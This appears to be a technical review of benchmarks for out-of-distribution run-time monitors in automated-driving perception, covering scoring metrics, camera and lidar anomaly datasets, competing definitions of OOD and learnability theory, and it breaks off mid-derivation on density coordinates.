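# Benchmarking out-of-distribution monitors for automated driving on camera, lidar and time-series data

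## What a run-time monitor does and how it is scored

An automated vehicle uses neural networks, called perception models, to turn data from its cameras and other sensors into a description of the road, such as where the cars and cyclists are. A perception model learns from a fixed set of recordings and tends to work well on inputs that resemble them. The vehicle can also encounter things missing from the recordings, such as a moose, a fallen mattress or a certain kind of fog. A run-time monitor checks a perception model while it operates and raises an alarm when the vehicle should not rely on the model's output. The vehicle can then slow down, ask a human to take over or switch to another fallback.

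Inputs that resemble the perception model's training data are in-distribution (ID), and those that don't are out-of-distribution (OOD). In this field, a benchmark is a shared set of test data with an agreed scoring rule, used to check whether a monitor raises its alarm on the right inputs before anyone relies on it in traffic. Researchers define the boundary between ID and OOD in competing ways, so benchmark designers have to state how their OOD inputs differ from the training data.

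### Sensors and perception models

A camera records a dense grid of coloured pixels, which shows appearance in detail but does not measure distance directly. A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses, and it works in the dark. Each sweep returns a point cloud, a set of points with three coordinates each and usually the strength of the echo. The points are sparse and become sparser with range. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) recorded unfamiliar objects on roads with eight cameras and a lidar, and even with the lidar's 128 beams, an object returned fewer than 50 points on average.

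An object detector takes such data and produces boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. A 3D detector's boxes also have a distance, a size and a heading. A segmentation model instead assigns a label to every pixel or lidar point. Training fixes the list of labels, so a model either treats an object outside the list as background or assigns it a known class, often with high confidence.

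The high confidence comes partly from how networks compute probabilities. Suppose a classifier has four classes (car, truck, cyclist, pedestrian) and an image of a deer produces a raw score of 4 for car and 0 for each of the others. Most networks convert raw scores z into probabilities with the softmax formula, exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), which forces the probabilities of the known classes to sum to one. Car gets 95% in this example, and it would also get 95% with raw scores of −6 for car and −10 for the rest, because only the differences count. An image that matches every class poorly can therefore get the same confidence as one that matches a single class well. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, also use a deer as their example and attribute the high confidence to the fast growth of the exponential function.

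Training is the other part of the explanation. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *VOS* that developers normally optimise a network on ID data alone, so nothing in training penalises high confidence on other data. They trained a small classifier on three clusters of points, and it remained highly confident in regions far from all three. A detector trained on BDD-100k, a large collection of driving images, gave a moose a high-confidence label. Nekrasov and colleagues found that their lidar segmentation models also tended to label the unfamiliar objects as ordinary ones with high confidence.

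### How a monitor attaches to the model

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022), the monitor, called a "supervisor", computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for each input and compares it with a threshold. A higher score means the input is less familiar. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Otherwise, the vehicle accepts the model's output.

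A monitor can use the sensor input, the network's internal activations or the network's output. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built an input monitor for a runway detector in aircraft. It measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and rejects the image if any value is extreme relative to the training set. They also built a monitor that checks whether activations fall within ranges typical of correct detections. They would reserve the name "OOD monitor" for the input kind, since unusual activations may come from an unusual input or from the model's error on an ordinary one. The distinction is sensible, but most papers use "OOD detection" for all these kinds of monitoring, and a benchmark needs only the monitor's score.

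Most scores belong to one of five families:

- Confidence methods use the model's class probabilities or raw scores, and weak support for every known class gives a high OOD score.
- Feature-distance methods measure how far an object's activations lie from those of the training classes.
- Density methods fit a probability distribution to the training data or their activations and give improbable inputs a high score.
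- Reconstruction methods train a network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, then use the rebuilding error as the score.
- Ensemble methods run several networks, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and measure the disagreement.

The deer example shows why the choice matters. One confidence method, the energy score, is −log Σ exp(z_j), which keeps the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards. The scores of 4 and 0 give an energy of about −4.1, while −6 and −10 give +5.9, so the energy score clearly separates two inputs that softmax rates at the same 95%. The amount of computation matters too. The random-switching method that Nitsch and colleagues used for comparison needed 100 passes through the network for each object, which is a heavy load for a computer in a moving car. Their own method needs a single pass and a distance to the predicted class.

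What a monitor can catch also depends on the kind of change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the standard example of covariate shift, a change in how known things appear: a model learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relation p(y|x) between an input and its correct label stays the same. A semantic shift is a change in what is present, such as a deer appearing when the model's classes are all road users. A monitor that checks brightness may well detect nightfall but is nearly useless for detecting a deer in daylight. Not every alarm at night helps the driver, because the perception model may still work well in the dark. The model may also fail on a familiar scene. Some researchers therefore score monitors by the perception errors they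 catch.

### Turning scores into a grade

Nearly all benchmarks treat the monitor as a binary classifier and measure how well its scores separate in-distribution (ID) from out-of-distribution (OOD) samples. A sample may be an image, a bounding box, a pixel or a lidar point.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives it as AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻), where S⁺ is the score of a randomly drawn OOD sample and S⁻ is the score of a randomly drawn ID sample. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

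Average precision (AP) is the average of a monitor's precision across thresholds, weighted by the increase in recall at each one. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall is the share of OOD samples that the monitor catches. As the threshold falls past each distinct score, recall R_j rises or stays the same, while precision P_j can rise or fall. The formula is AP = Σ (R_j − R_{j−1}) P_j. AP is also called AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, although some software computes that area slightly differently.

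FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. It sounds unambiguous, but authors disagree on which class is "positive":

- With ID as the positive class, the threshold keeps 95% of ID samples, and FPR95 is the share of OOD samples that the monitor accepts as ID.
- With OOD as the positive class, the threshold catches 95% of OOD samples, and FPR95 is the share of ID samples that set off a false alarm.

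Take 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar objects, with these invented scores:

| OOD score | ID objects | OOD objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 17 |
| 0.30 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.5 keeps 19 of the 20 ID objects. Three OOD objects score below it and pass as familiar, so the ID-positive FPR95 is 3/20, or 15%. To catch 19 of the 20 OOD objects, the threshold has to drop to 0.15. At that level 14 of the 20 ID objects raise an alarm, and the OOD-positive FPR95 is 70%. Lower is better in both conventions. A reader who met the two figures in two papers would conclude that one monitor is far superior, when in fact it is the same monitor with the same scores. (Its AUROC is 0.84, whichever class counts as positive.)

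Such misreadings are easy to make because papers differ on which class is positive. Object detection papers usually treat ID as positive, as Du and colleagues do, while anomaly segmentation papers usually treat OOD as positive. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), Becktor, Schöller and colleagues found papers that cite one another but swap the definitions without explanation. Papers from 2026 still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* counts OOD samples accepted as ID as false positives, while *What Information Matters?* counts ID samples flagged as OOD. Even an explicitly stated positive class can mislead. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD the positive class but sets the FPR95 threshold at 95% of ID data. It is safer to check which group of samples sets the threshold.

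A developer can set a threshold from ID data before the vehicle is deployed, but cannot set one to catch 95% of the unfamiliar objects it will meet, because their scores are not yet known. The OOD-positive figure still shows how many false alarms a monitor raises when it misses almost nothing on the test set. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, recommend that researchers choose one threshold from ID data, or from separate OOD data, and hold it fixed across all the final tests. They also note that AUROC ignores the width of the gap between ID and OOD scores. Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in how much a small threshold error affects their performance.

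### When unfamiliar things are rare

The invented example had equal numbers of OOD and ID objects, but on real roads ID objects outnumber OOD objects. If every ID object is repeated a hundred times, there are 2,000 ID objects and 20 OOD objects. AUROC and FPR95, in either convention, stay the same because they are calculated from rates within each group, but AP falls from 0.89 to 0.13. The 17 OOD objects that score 0.90 now rank below 100 ID objects that score 0.95, so most alarms are false even at a strict threshold.

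*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) used random scores and found that the chance level of AP roughly followed the share of anomalies, whereas AUROC stayed around 0.5 at every class balance. At extreme imbalance, though, a single lucky run of random scores could reach an AUROC of about 0.75.

Anomalies are rarer in real lidar data than in the example. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) counts 87,499 anomalous points among the 193.9 million in the STU validation set, or about one in 2,200. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a deep ensemble (several separately trained networks) has an AUROC of 90.93% and an AP of 6.94% on that set. The AUROC makes the monitor look good and the AP makes it look very poor, although anomalies are so rare that this AP is still about 150 times the chance level.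 AP is the more useful measure for anyone who has to act on the alarms.

FPR95 also needs to be converted into counts. Zhang and colleagues report an OOD-positive FPR95 of 34.85% for LIDO, a method that uses only lidar. Over 1,960 sweeps, that means LIDO flagged 67.5 million ordinary points, or roughly 34,000 per sweep. When they added context from the eight cameras, FPR95 fell to 10.61% and AP rose from 27.54% to 35.67%. This is a large gain by their own measurement, but it still leaves about 10,000 ordinary points wrongly flagged per sweep.

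### What a benchmark must supply

A benchmark must first name the training set, because an object is OOD only relative to the data a model was trained on. In tests by Du and colleagues, a monitor using one feature-distance score accepted 96% of unfamiliar objects as ID when the detector was trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and 58% when it was trained on BDD-100k. The unfamiliar images came from MS-COCO in both tests.

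A benchmark also needs ID test data that the model has not trained on, preferably from the same sensors and roads as the OOD data. Otherwise a monitor may score well just by detecting a change of camera. Nekrasov and colleagues therefore recorded two extra sequences without anomalies, to narrow the gap between their own lidar data and SemanticKITTI, the older lidar dataset they train on.

Which monitor scores better can depend on the choice of OOD test data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two methods, ODIN and SNGP, on classifiers of small photographs, with each threshold set to flag 5% of ID images. On OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, a general photo collection, ODIN missed 4.3% and SNGP missed 14.1%. On photographs of house numbers, ODIN missed 50.9% and SNGP missed 5.0%.

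Labels have to match the level at which the monitor acts. A monitor that scores boxes needs labelled boxes around the unfamiliar objects. A label for the whole image is not enough, because most of a street scene containing a moose is still familiar. Results can differ sharply between levels. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the STU protocol and scores both points and whole objects. Under that protocol, the deep ensemble with the AUROC of 90.93% on points recovered only 17.7% of the anomalous objects. An object-level monitor for a detector also misses any object without a box, because it scores only the boxes that the detector proposes.

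The last requirement is a metric with clearly stated conventions, including which samples set the threshold and what share of the test samples are OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports AP separately for each share of OOD samples, because an AP measured when one sample in ten is OOD cannot be compared with one measured when one in two thousand is.

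## Surveys: how few benchmarks combine real roads, camera, lidar and sequences

Ideally, a benchmark for a vehicle with cameras and a lidar supplies data from both sensors, recorded in sequence on real roads, and a training set that defines what is familiar. Researchers often say such data are scarce, and counting the public datasets is a simple way to test this.

*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) is an early survey of datasets that show the road from the vehicle's viewpoint and mark anomalies in individual pixels or points. It lists 16 that were public on 1 February 2023, although five of them, all from the CODA family, mark anomalies only with boxes. Four of the 16, also from CODA, had lidar data, but their anomalies were labelled only in the camera images. The rest had no lidar. None of the four had sequences, so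 no dataset on the list, real or simulated, combined lidar with sequences.

The survey also explains the shortage. Strange objects rarely appear in ordinary street scenes, so a team usually has to choose them and place them on the road, and it cannot record ones that would create real danger. Many teams have therefore pasted objects into existing images or used a simulator.

*AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) estimates that only around 5 to 10% of driving datasets are designed for anomaly detection, but shows no calculation. It cites the 2023 survey and *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022), which the 2023 survey describes as an overview of methods, not datasets. The 2023 survey gives a count of 16 anomaly detection datasets but no total for all driving datasets. If those 16 were 5 to 10% of the total, there would be between 160 and 320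 driving datasets. That is plausible, but the estimate is an informed guess by people who know the field well (Bogdoll is the first author of all three papers).

### The inventory

The AnoVox and STU papers both extend the 2023 list in their comparison tables. AnoVox adds seven datasets, and STU adds itself and SOD, a set of small road obstacles. The table below merges the two tables and adds four datasets from 2026. Three come from *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026), which introduced the LIDO method. The fourth comes from *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026).

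"Pasted" means that unfamiliar objects were digitally inserted into a real scene. "Shifted" means that, according to AnoVox, the training and test data come from different domains. Cityscapes is a widely used set of labelled street images, and CARLA is a driving simulator. Where two sizes appear, the first is from AnoVox and the second from STU.

| Dataset | Scene | Camera | Lidar | Sequences | Frames | Labels | Training set |
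|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Real | Yes | No | Yes | 2,104 / 1,068 | Image mask | None named |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Real | Yes | No | No | 375 | Image mask | None named |
| BDD-Anomaly | Real | Yes | No | No | 810 | Image mask | BDD100K |
| Vistas-NP | Real | Yes | No | No | 11,167 | Image mask | Mapillary Vistas |
| YouTubeCrash | Real | Yes | No | Yes | 2,400 | 2D box | YouTubeCrash |
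| RoadAnomaly21 | Real | Yes | No | No | 110 | Image mask | Cityscapes, shifted |
| RoadObstacle21 | Real | Yes | No | Yes | 412 | Image mask | Cityscapes, shifted |
| Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) | Real | Yes | No | Yes | 1,129 | Image mask | Cityscapes, shifted |
| CODA-KITTI | Real | Yes | Yes | No | 309 | 2D box | KITTI |
| CODA-nuScenes | Real | Yes | Yes | No | 134 | 2D box | nuScenes |
| CODA-ONCE | Real | Yes | Yes | No | 1,057 | 2D box | ONCE |
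| CODA2022-ONCE | Real | Yes | Yes | No | 1,057 / 717 | 2D box | ONCE |
| CODA2022-SODA10M | Real | Yes | No | No | 8,711 / 4,167 | 2D box | SODA10M |
| SOD | Real | Yes | Yes | Disputed | 990 | Mask | None named |
| STU | Real | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9,982 | Point mask | SemanticKITTI, own sequences |
| DriveOSS | Real | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12,661 | Point mask | Own training split |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | Yes | No | No | 1,030 | Image mask | Cityscapes |
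| WD-Pascal | Pasted | Yes | No | No | 70 | Image mask | WildDash |
| nuScenes-OoD | Pasted | No | Yes | No | 6,019 | Point mask | nuScenes |
| SemanticPOSS-OoD | Pasted | No | Yes | No | 500 | Point mask | SemanticPOSS |
| SemanticKITTI-OoD | Pasted | No | Yes | No | 4,071 | Point mask | SemanticKITTI |
| GTACrash | Simulated | Yes | No | Yes | 154,400 | 2D box | GTA V |
| StreetHazards | Simulated | Yes | No | Yes | 1,500 | Image mask | CARLA, shifted |
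| Synthetic Fire Hydrants | Simulated | Yes | No | No | 30,000 | 2D box | CARLA, shifted |
| Synthetic Crosswalks | Simulated | Yes | No | No | 20,000 | 2D box | CARLA, shifted |
| CARLA-WildLife | Simulated | Yes | No | Yes | 1,210 | Image mask | CARLA |
| MUAD | Simulated | Yes | No | No | 4,641 | Image mask | MUAD |
| DeepAccident | Simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes | 57,000 | 3D box | CARLA |
| AnoVox | Simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes | 245,600 | Image, point and voxel masks | CARLA |

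Only two of the 29 rows, STU and DriveOSS, combine real roads, camera, lidar and sequences. Requiring lidar excludes 17 rows, sequences 17 or 18 (depending on how SOD is classified), real roads 13, and camera three. Three rows list no training set, and another six list a shifted one.

Requiring lidar and requiring sequences also tend to exclude different datasets. Some older video sets, such as Lost and Found, have no lidar, while the CODA sets with lidar consist of single frames. Mosco and colleagues drew a random object for each lidar sweep, so their objects do not persist from one sweep to the next. Only STU, DriveOSS, SOD and two simulated sets, DeepAccident and AnoVox, meet both requirements. In AnoVox's own table, 17 of the 23 datasets lack lidar and 14 lack sequences. The six datasets this report adds to that table all have lidar.

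Several datasets that nearly qualify are not in the table. *Enhancing Highway Safety* (2025) has 48,144 labelled camera and lidar frames, including real crashes on a German motorway, but the sensors stood beside the road. Two datasets from 2025 have both camera and lidar data but are simulated. CARLA-OOD, from *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, places 34 obstacles in front of the vehicle, and *Detecting What Matters* has 11 kinds of unfamiliar object in 6,351 samples.

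The count also excludes protocols that relabel an existing dataset, unless the source tables already list them. For example, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats SemanticKITTI's "other-structure" and "other-object" classes as OOD. Because a relabelled dataset can already have real roads, both sensors and sequences, including such protocols would bring the count above two.

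### How well the two real benchmarks meet the conditions

STU contains only clear daytime scenes, and most of its training data come from SemanticKITTI, whose lidar has 64 beams instead of STU's 128. DriveOSS has six cameras and a 128-beam lidar, and also covers night, cloud, rain and snow. Of its 12,661 frames, 4,624 are ordinary frames for training and validation. The other 8,037, fewer than STU's 9,982, are in the part with unfamiliar objects. Its test set has 16 sequences, with only two each for night, cloud, rain and snow, so a monitor's result in snow is based on 352 frames.

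The training split of DriveOSS is small too, at 2,240 frames, so Yan and colleagues also trained their models on SemanticKITTI and on Panoptic-CUDAL, a set recorded in rain with the same model of lidar. Even so, the best segmentation model's score fell from 58.35% on the ordinary validation scenes to 40.99% on the familiar parts of the test scenes. The score measures the overlap between predicted and labelled points, averaged over the known classes. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in environment and appearance. A monitor tested on DriveOSS may therefore raise alarms at familiar things that look different, even though the benchmark supplies its own training set.

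A "yes" under sequences means only that the benchmark provides frames in order. It may not test how a monitor uses that order. Yan and colleagues list this among the limitations of DriveOSS, which currently scores single frames and makes no explicit use of time.

### Where the source tables disagree

The dataset sizes in the AnoVox and STU tables mostly agree once test and validation frames are added together, except for the two CODA2022 sets. AnoVox lists these at 1,057 and 8,711 frames, while STU and the 2023 survey list them at 717 and 4,167. The AnoVox figures add up to 9,768, exactly twice the total of the other pair, so the smaller figures probably cover one half of an evenly split dataset.

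The AnoVox table lists 2,104 frames for Lost and Found, while the STU table lists 1,068. The difference may be the training frames, since STU's column covers only test and validation data. Both tables list 42 object types for the dataset, but *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) lists 37.

The STU table marks SOD as having no temporal data but also lists five sequences from two streets for it. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* includes SOD, under the name LidarSOD, among its datasets for work on video. The sequences therefore probably exist, which would make SOD a third dataset with real roads, camera, lidar and sequences. It would still lack a named training set, and Nekrasov and colleagues object that its 16-beam lidar differs too much from the lidars used to record the usual training data.

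The term "related dataset" also has different meanings in the tables. AnoVox lists the data that define normality, while STU mostly lists the source of the frames. For RoadObstacle21, AnoVox lists Cityscapes and STU lists nothing. STU lists the original dataset for the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, where AnoVox lists nothing. The training-set column above follows AnoVox for every dataset that AnoVox covers.

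Even an undisputed frame count is a poor measure of variety. The labelled frames in SOS come from 20 sequences, and the 2023 survey calls them highly redundant. AnoVox's 245,600 frames come from 1,228 simulated drives of 200 frames each, including the ordinary drives meant for training.

### Is there still no dedicated lidar benchmark?

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, July 2025) states that lidar-based OOD detection has "no dedicated benchmark dataset". Taken literally, this was already wrong, because STU had come out two months earlier and AnoVox had offered simulated lidar data with point labels since 2024. The review's list of datasets includes neither. DriveOSS has since provided another counterexample.

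A narrower version of the claim still holds for 3D object detectors, since none of the 16 real datasets in the table labels unfamiliar objects with 3D boxes. CODA has boxes only in the camera image, and STU and DriveOSS label points. STU's instance labels separate unfamiliar objects from each other, so a researcher could fit boxes around them. But its annotators put all familiar things in the anomaly sequences into a single class, so a researcher cannot use those labels to check whether a detector still tells a car from a cyclist. DriveOSS keeps 19 familiar classes, which helps a segmentation model more than a box detector.

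Li and colleagues also complain that the field has few varied real-world datasets and relies heavily on synthetic objects and new splits of existing datasets. This still holds, as three of the four datasets from 2026 in the table consist of existing lidar recordings with synthetic objects added.

### Why the large driving datasets do not fill the gap

nuScenes and Waymo are large public driving datasets with cameras and lidar. Their segmentation sets have about 40,000 and 46,000 labelled lidar sweeps, several times as many as STU. But as Nekrasov and colleagues point out, the teams behind them recorded typical driving in cities, where a foreign object on the road is rare. When one does appear, annotators tend to put it into a general category like "other object", which benchmarks then exclude from scoring.

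Searching the recordings therefore yields little. CODA-nuScenes, which the CODA team built from uncommon classes in nuScenes, has only 134 frames. Mosco and colleagues warn that anomalies in the CODA sets may also occur in the training data. Nekrasov and colleagues give the same warning, with traffic cones and barriers as examples. A model trained on data that includes barriers may treat them as ordinary background, and a monitor that does not flag them may be correct.

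Recording more traffic would not solve this. *AnoVox* argues that unlabelled data from a whole fleet would certainly contain anomalies, so only a simulator can supply a large training set known to be free of them. Nekrasov and colleagues took an easier precaution by choosing objects that the labels of SemanticKITTI and nuScenes did not cover. This reduces the risk, but those objects could still appear unlabelled in the two datasets.

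Some real lidar data with unfamiliar objects exist but are not public. Nekrasov and colleagues name two proprietary sets for benchmarking road anomalies, TOR4D and Rare4D, and a third closed set, UDI, which researchers have used to test open-set segmentation (labelling known classes while also marking unknown objects). The 2023 survey left out TOR4D and Rare4D because they are not public. The scarcity is therefore partly a lack of access, and outsiders cannot rerun a published result on these sets or test a new monitor on the same scenes. STU's test set is also private, but anyone can submit predictions for scoring, and its training and validation sequences are public.

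## Theory: why the boundary of a distribution is hard to define

Even when the training set is known, it can be unclear what counts as OOD. Some of the unfamiliar objects in STU, for example, may appear unlabelled in its training data. Whether they would then be OOD depends on the definition, and researchers use at least three.

### Three definitions and one dog

Suppose a detector is trained on city recordings that occasionally show dogs. The annotators labelled cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but not the dogs. A vehicle using the detector then encounters a dog.

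In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) define an input as OOD if its true class is not among those the model learned. A dog is therefore OOD for a model with no dog class, however many dogs the recordings contain. This definition picks out inputs that the model cannot classify correctly, and a benchmark designer can apply it by comparing two lists of classes. But it requires the monitor to flag objects that the detector may have learned to ignore.

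Under a second definition, used by Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, an input is OOD if it came from a distribution other than the training distribution, whatever its class label. If the vehicle meets dogs about as often as the recordings show them, the dog is ID. This definition also covers fog, night and a new sensor, which leave the label set unchanged, but it is harder to apply to rare things. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish an outlier, which may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, from an input that comes from a different distribution. A dog that appears in one training frame in 100,000 is an outlier and still ID, but a monitor given a single image can hardly distinguish it from an input that is OOD.

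Safety engineers often base the boundary on the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety claims hold only inside the ODD, so the vehicle needs to detect when it has left. Dogs belong in a city, so the dog is ID by this definition, but it could be OOD if the ODD covered only fenced motorways. However, a model may not have learned everything in its ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. They count such a sign as inside the ODD but OOD for the model, and the unlabelled dog is a similar case. They also note that the ODD of a fully autonomous vehicle is the whole world, in which case nothing can be outside it.

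The definitions disagree on other cases too:

| Case | Outside the label set | Outside the training data | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled dog in a city | Yes | No | No |
| Car in snow, with snow in the ODD but not in the recordings | No | Yes | No |
| Car in fog, with fog in the recordings but not in the ODD | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese traffic sign, for a sign classifier trained and approved for Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes |

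A benchmark of unfamiliar objects can reasonably use the label set to define which objects are unfamiliar, provided its designers also search the training recordings for those objects. Designers who use a simulator can skip this search because they decide what counts as normal, as the AnoVox team did. Anyone who only wants to know whether the vehicle will brake for a dog can ignore novelty and score the detector's errors.

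### Why no detector works against everything

Fang and colleagues also asked whether an algorithm can learn to detect OOD data at all. They used PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of when a learner can generalise from examples. In their setting, the algorithm receives n labelled examples from the ID distribution and none from the OOD distribution. It then faces a mixture of the two, with an unknown OOD share α. The risk of a detector is its average loss:

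R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

Here R_in is the average loss on ID inputs and R_out is the average loss on OOD inputs. The algorithm chooses from a fixed set of classifiers and may face any pair of ID and OOD distributions from a fixed set. OOD detection is learnable if, as n grows, one algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best available classifier at a single rate that holds for every pair.

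The training sample contains no information about the OOD distribution, so the algorithm produces the same detector whether the vehicle later encounters mattresses, moose or fog.

Overlap between the distributions makes the problem unsolvable. Suppose that 20% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs fall in a region where nobody can tell them apart, and that the detector classifies everything else correctly. If 10% of all inputs are OOD, accepting the region causes errors on 2% of inputs and flagging it causes errors on 18%. If 90% are OOD, the two figures swap. The right choice depends on the share of OOD inputs, α, which the detector does not know. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable when such an overlap can occur, provided that some classifier makes no errors on the ID data and some classifier makes none on the OOD data. A classifier that flags everything meets the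 second condition. An algorithm therefore cannot learn to handle every possible OOD distribution. The unlabelled dog is another case of overlap, because it is OOD under the label set but street images containing dogs belong to the training distribution.

Even when ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, any finite training set leaves gaps, and the algorithm cannot determine whether a gap contains unseen ID inputs or OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if a perfect classifier exists within a family simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. Their counterexample uses classifiers that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. All OOD inputs equal the missing number, which cannot be identified from any finite sample of the others. They also show that no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for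 every pair of ID and OOD distributions without overlap. When 10% of inputs are OOD, that limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

Reducing an input to one score adds another limitation. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates that whenever different inputs can share a score, some other distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores. If a monitor measures only brightness, for example, replacing each street image with an equally bright image of a deer would leave the scores unchanged, and the monitor's AUROC would be 0.5. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove more generally that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter.

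The problem predates deep learning. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) treats the two-class version of OOD detection as learning from positive examples only, and traces research on such learning to a 1987 paper by Natarajan.

### Which restrictions make it possible

These are worst-case results, and monitors often do well on actual test sets. Fang and colleagues identify several restrictions under which learning becomes possible:

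- **A finite set of possible inputs.** If ID and OOD do not overlap, a large enough network can then learn the boundary. A digital camera technically meets the condition, but even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 levels has more than 10^240 possible values, so this offers little practical comfort.
- **A finite number of ID distributions with a compatible classifier.** For each ID distribution, one classifier has to come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that may accompany it.
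- **Bounded densities and a perfect classifier.** The equal mixture of ID and OOD data must have a density that stays between two positive limits wherever data occur. The family of classifiers also has to be limited in complexity and include one that makes no errors.
- **A gap between ID and OOD.** Every OOD input lies at least some distance τ from every possible ID input, a situation known as far-OOD.

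Under the last restriction, if τ is known, the algorithm can draw a ball of that radius around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. This rejects every OOD input, and the balls gradually cover the ID region as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the method works even in an unbounded space, although the number of examples it needs may then depend on the ID distribution, which they call non-uniform learnability. Finding a number that is sufficient for every permitted distribution requires a further assumption, such as a known limit on the size of the ID region. The difference matters because developers would like to know how much driving to record before they start recording.

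Road objects probably do not leave such a gap. A distant dog changes only a few pixels of an otherwise familiar street, so any useful gap must be in the features a network computes. Fang and colleagues warn that near-OOD detection, where the unfamiliar data resemble the training data in content or style, may not be learnable, but they leave the question open. Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer it by showing that learning is possible without a fixed gap if the ID and OOD regions do not overlap and one of the two densities changes smoothly, with a known limit on how sharply it can change. That density must then fade out towards the boundary, so few difficult cases lie close to it. It is unknown whether street scenes meet this condition.

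### What a few kinds of OOD can show

A benchmark measures a monitor's performance on the kinds of unfamiliar objects it contains, such as mattresses and moose. Ten thousand more frames of the same objects would make that measurement more precise, but would not guarantee anything about the monitor's performance on a loose tyre. Extending the result to tyres requires assuming that they differ from familiar objects in features that the monitor also uses to detect mattresses and moose.

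Li, Lu and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They used the Mahalanobis distance, a feature-distance score that accounts for the features' spread and correlation. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a particular OOD set from ImageNet raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the 32 directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar objects made the monitor worse at detecting textures and at detecting plants and animals from another collection. A developer who tunes a monitor on a benchmark with few kinds of OOD data may therefore make it worse at detecting other kinds.

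Practice may also look better than theory because test sets are easy. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmarks may have favourable properties, such as clear separation between ID and OOD data. Similarly, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that detectors' performance quickly fell towards chance as the images became larger and more realistic. Those detectors are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but easy test images remain a concern.

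Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, adapts the theory to common evaluation metrics and still finds impossibility results, so a better metric will not remove the problem. Benchmark designers can instead list the kinds of OOD data they include, report a result for each, and hide some kinds from developers until the final test.

### Density depends on the coordinates

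Density methods flag inputs that are improbable given the training data, but this may not avoid the problem of defining OOD. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that such methods can fail even if the model matches the true density, because density depends on the coordinates that describe the input.

Suppose a lidar monitor learns how far away a certain kind of object usually appears. The density over range r is 0.02 per metre at 10 m and 0.004 per metre at 50 m, so the object at 50 m looks five times less familiar. Another engineer stores the inverse range u = 1/r. This is not an eccentric choice, since stereo cameras measure a shift between two images that is proportional to inverse range. The density in the new coordinate is:

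p(u) = p(r) · |dr/du| = p(r) · r²

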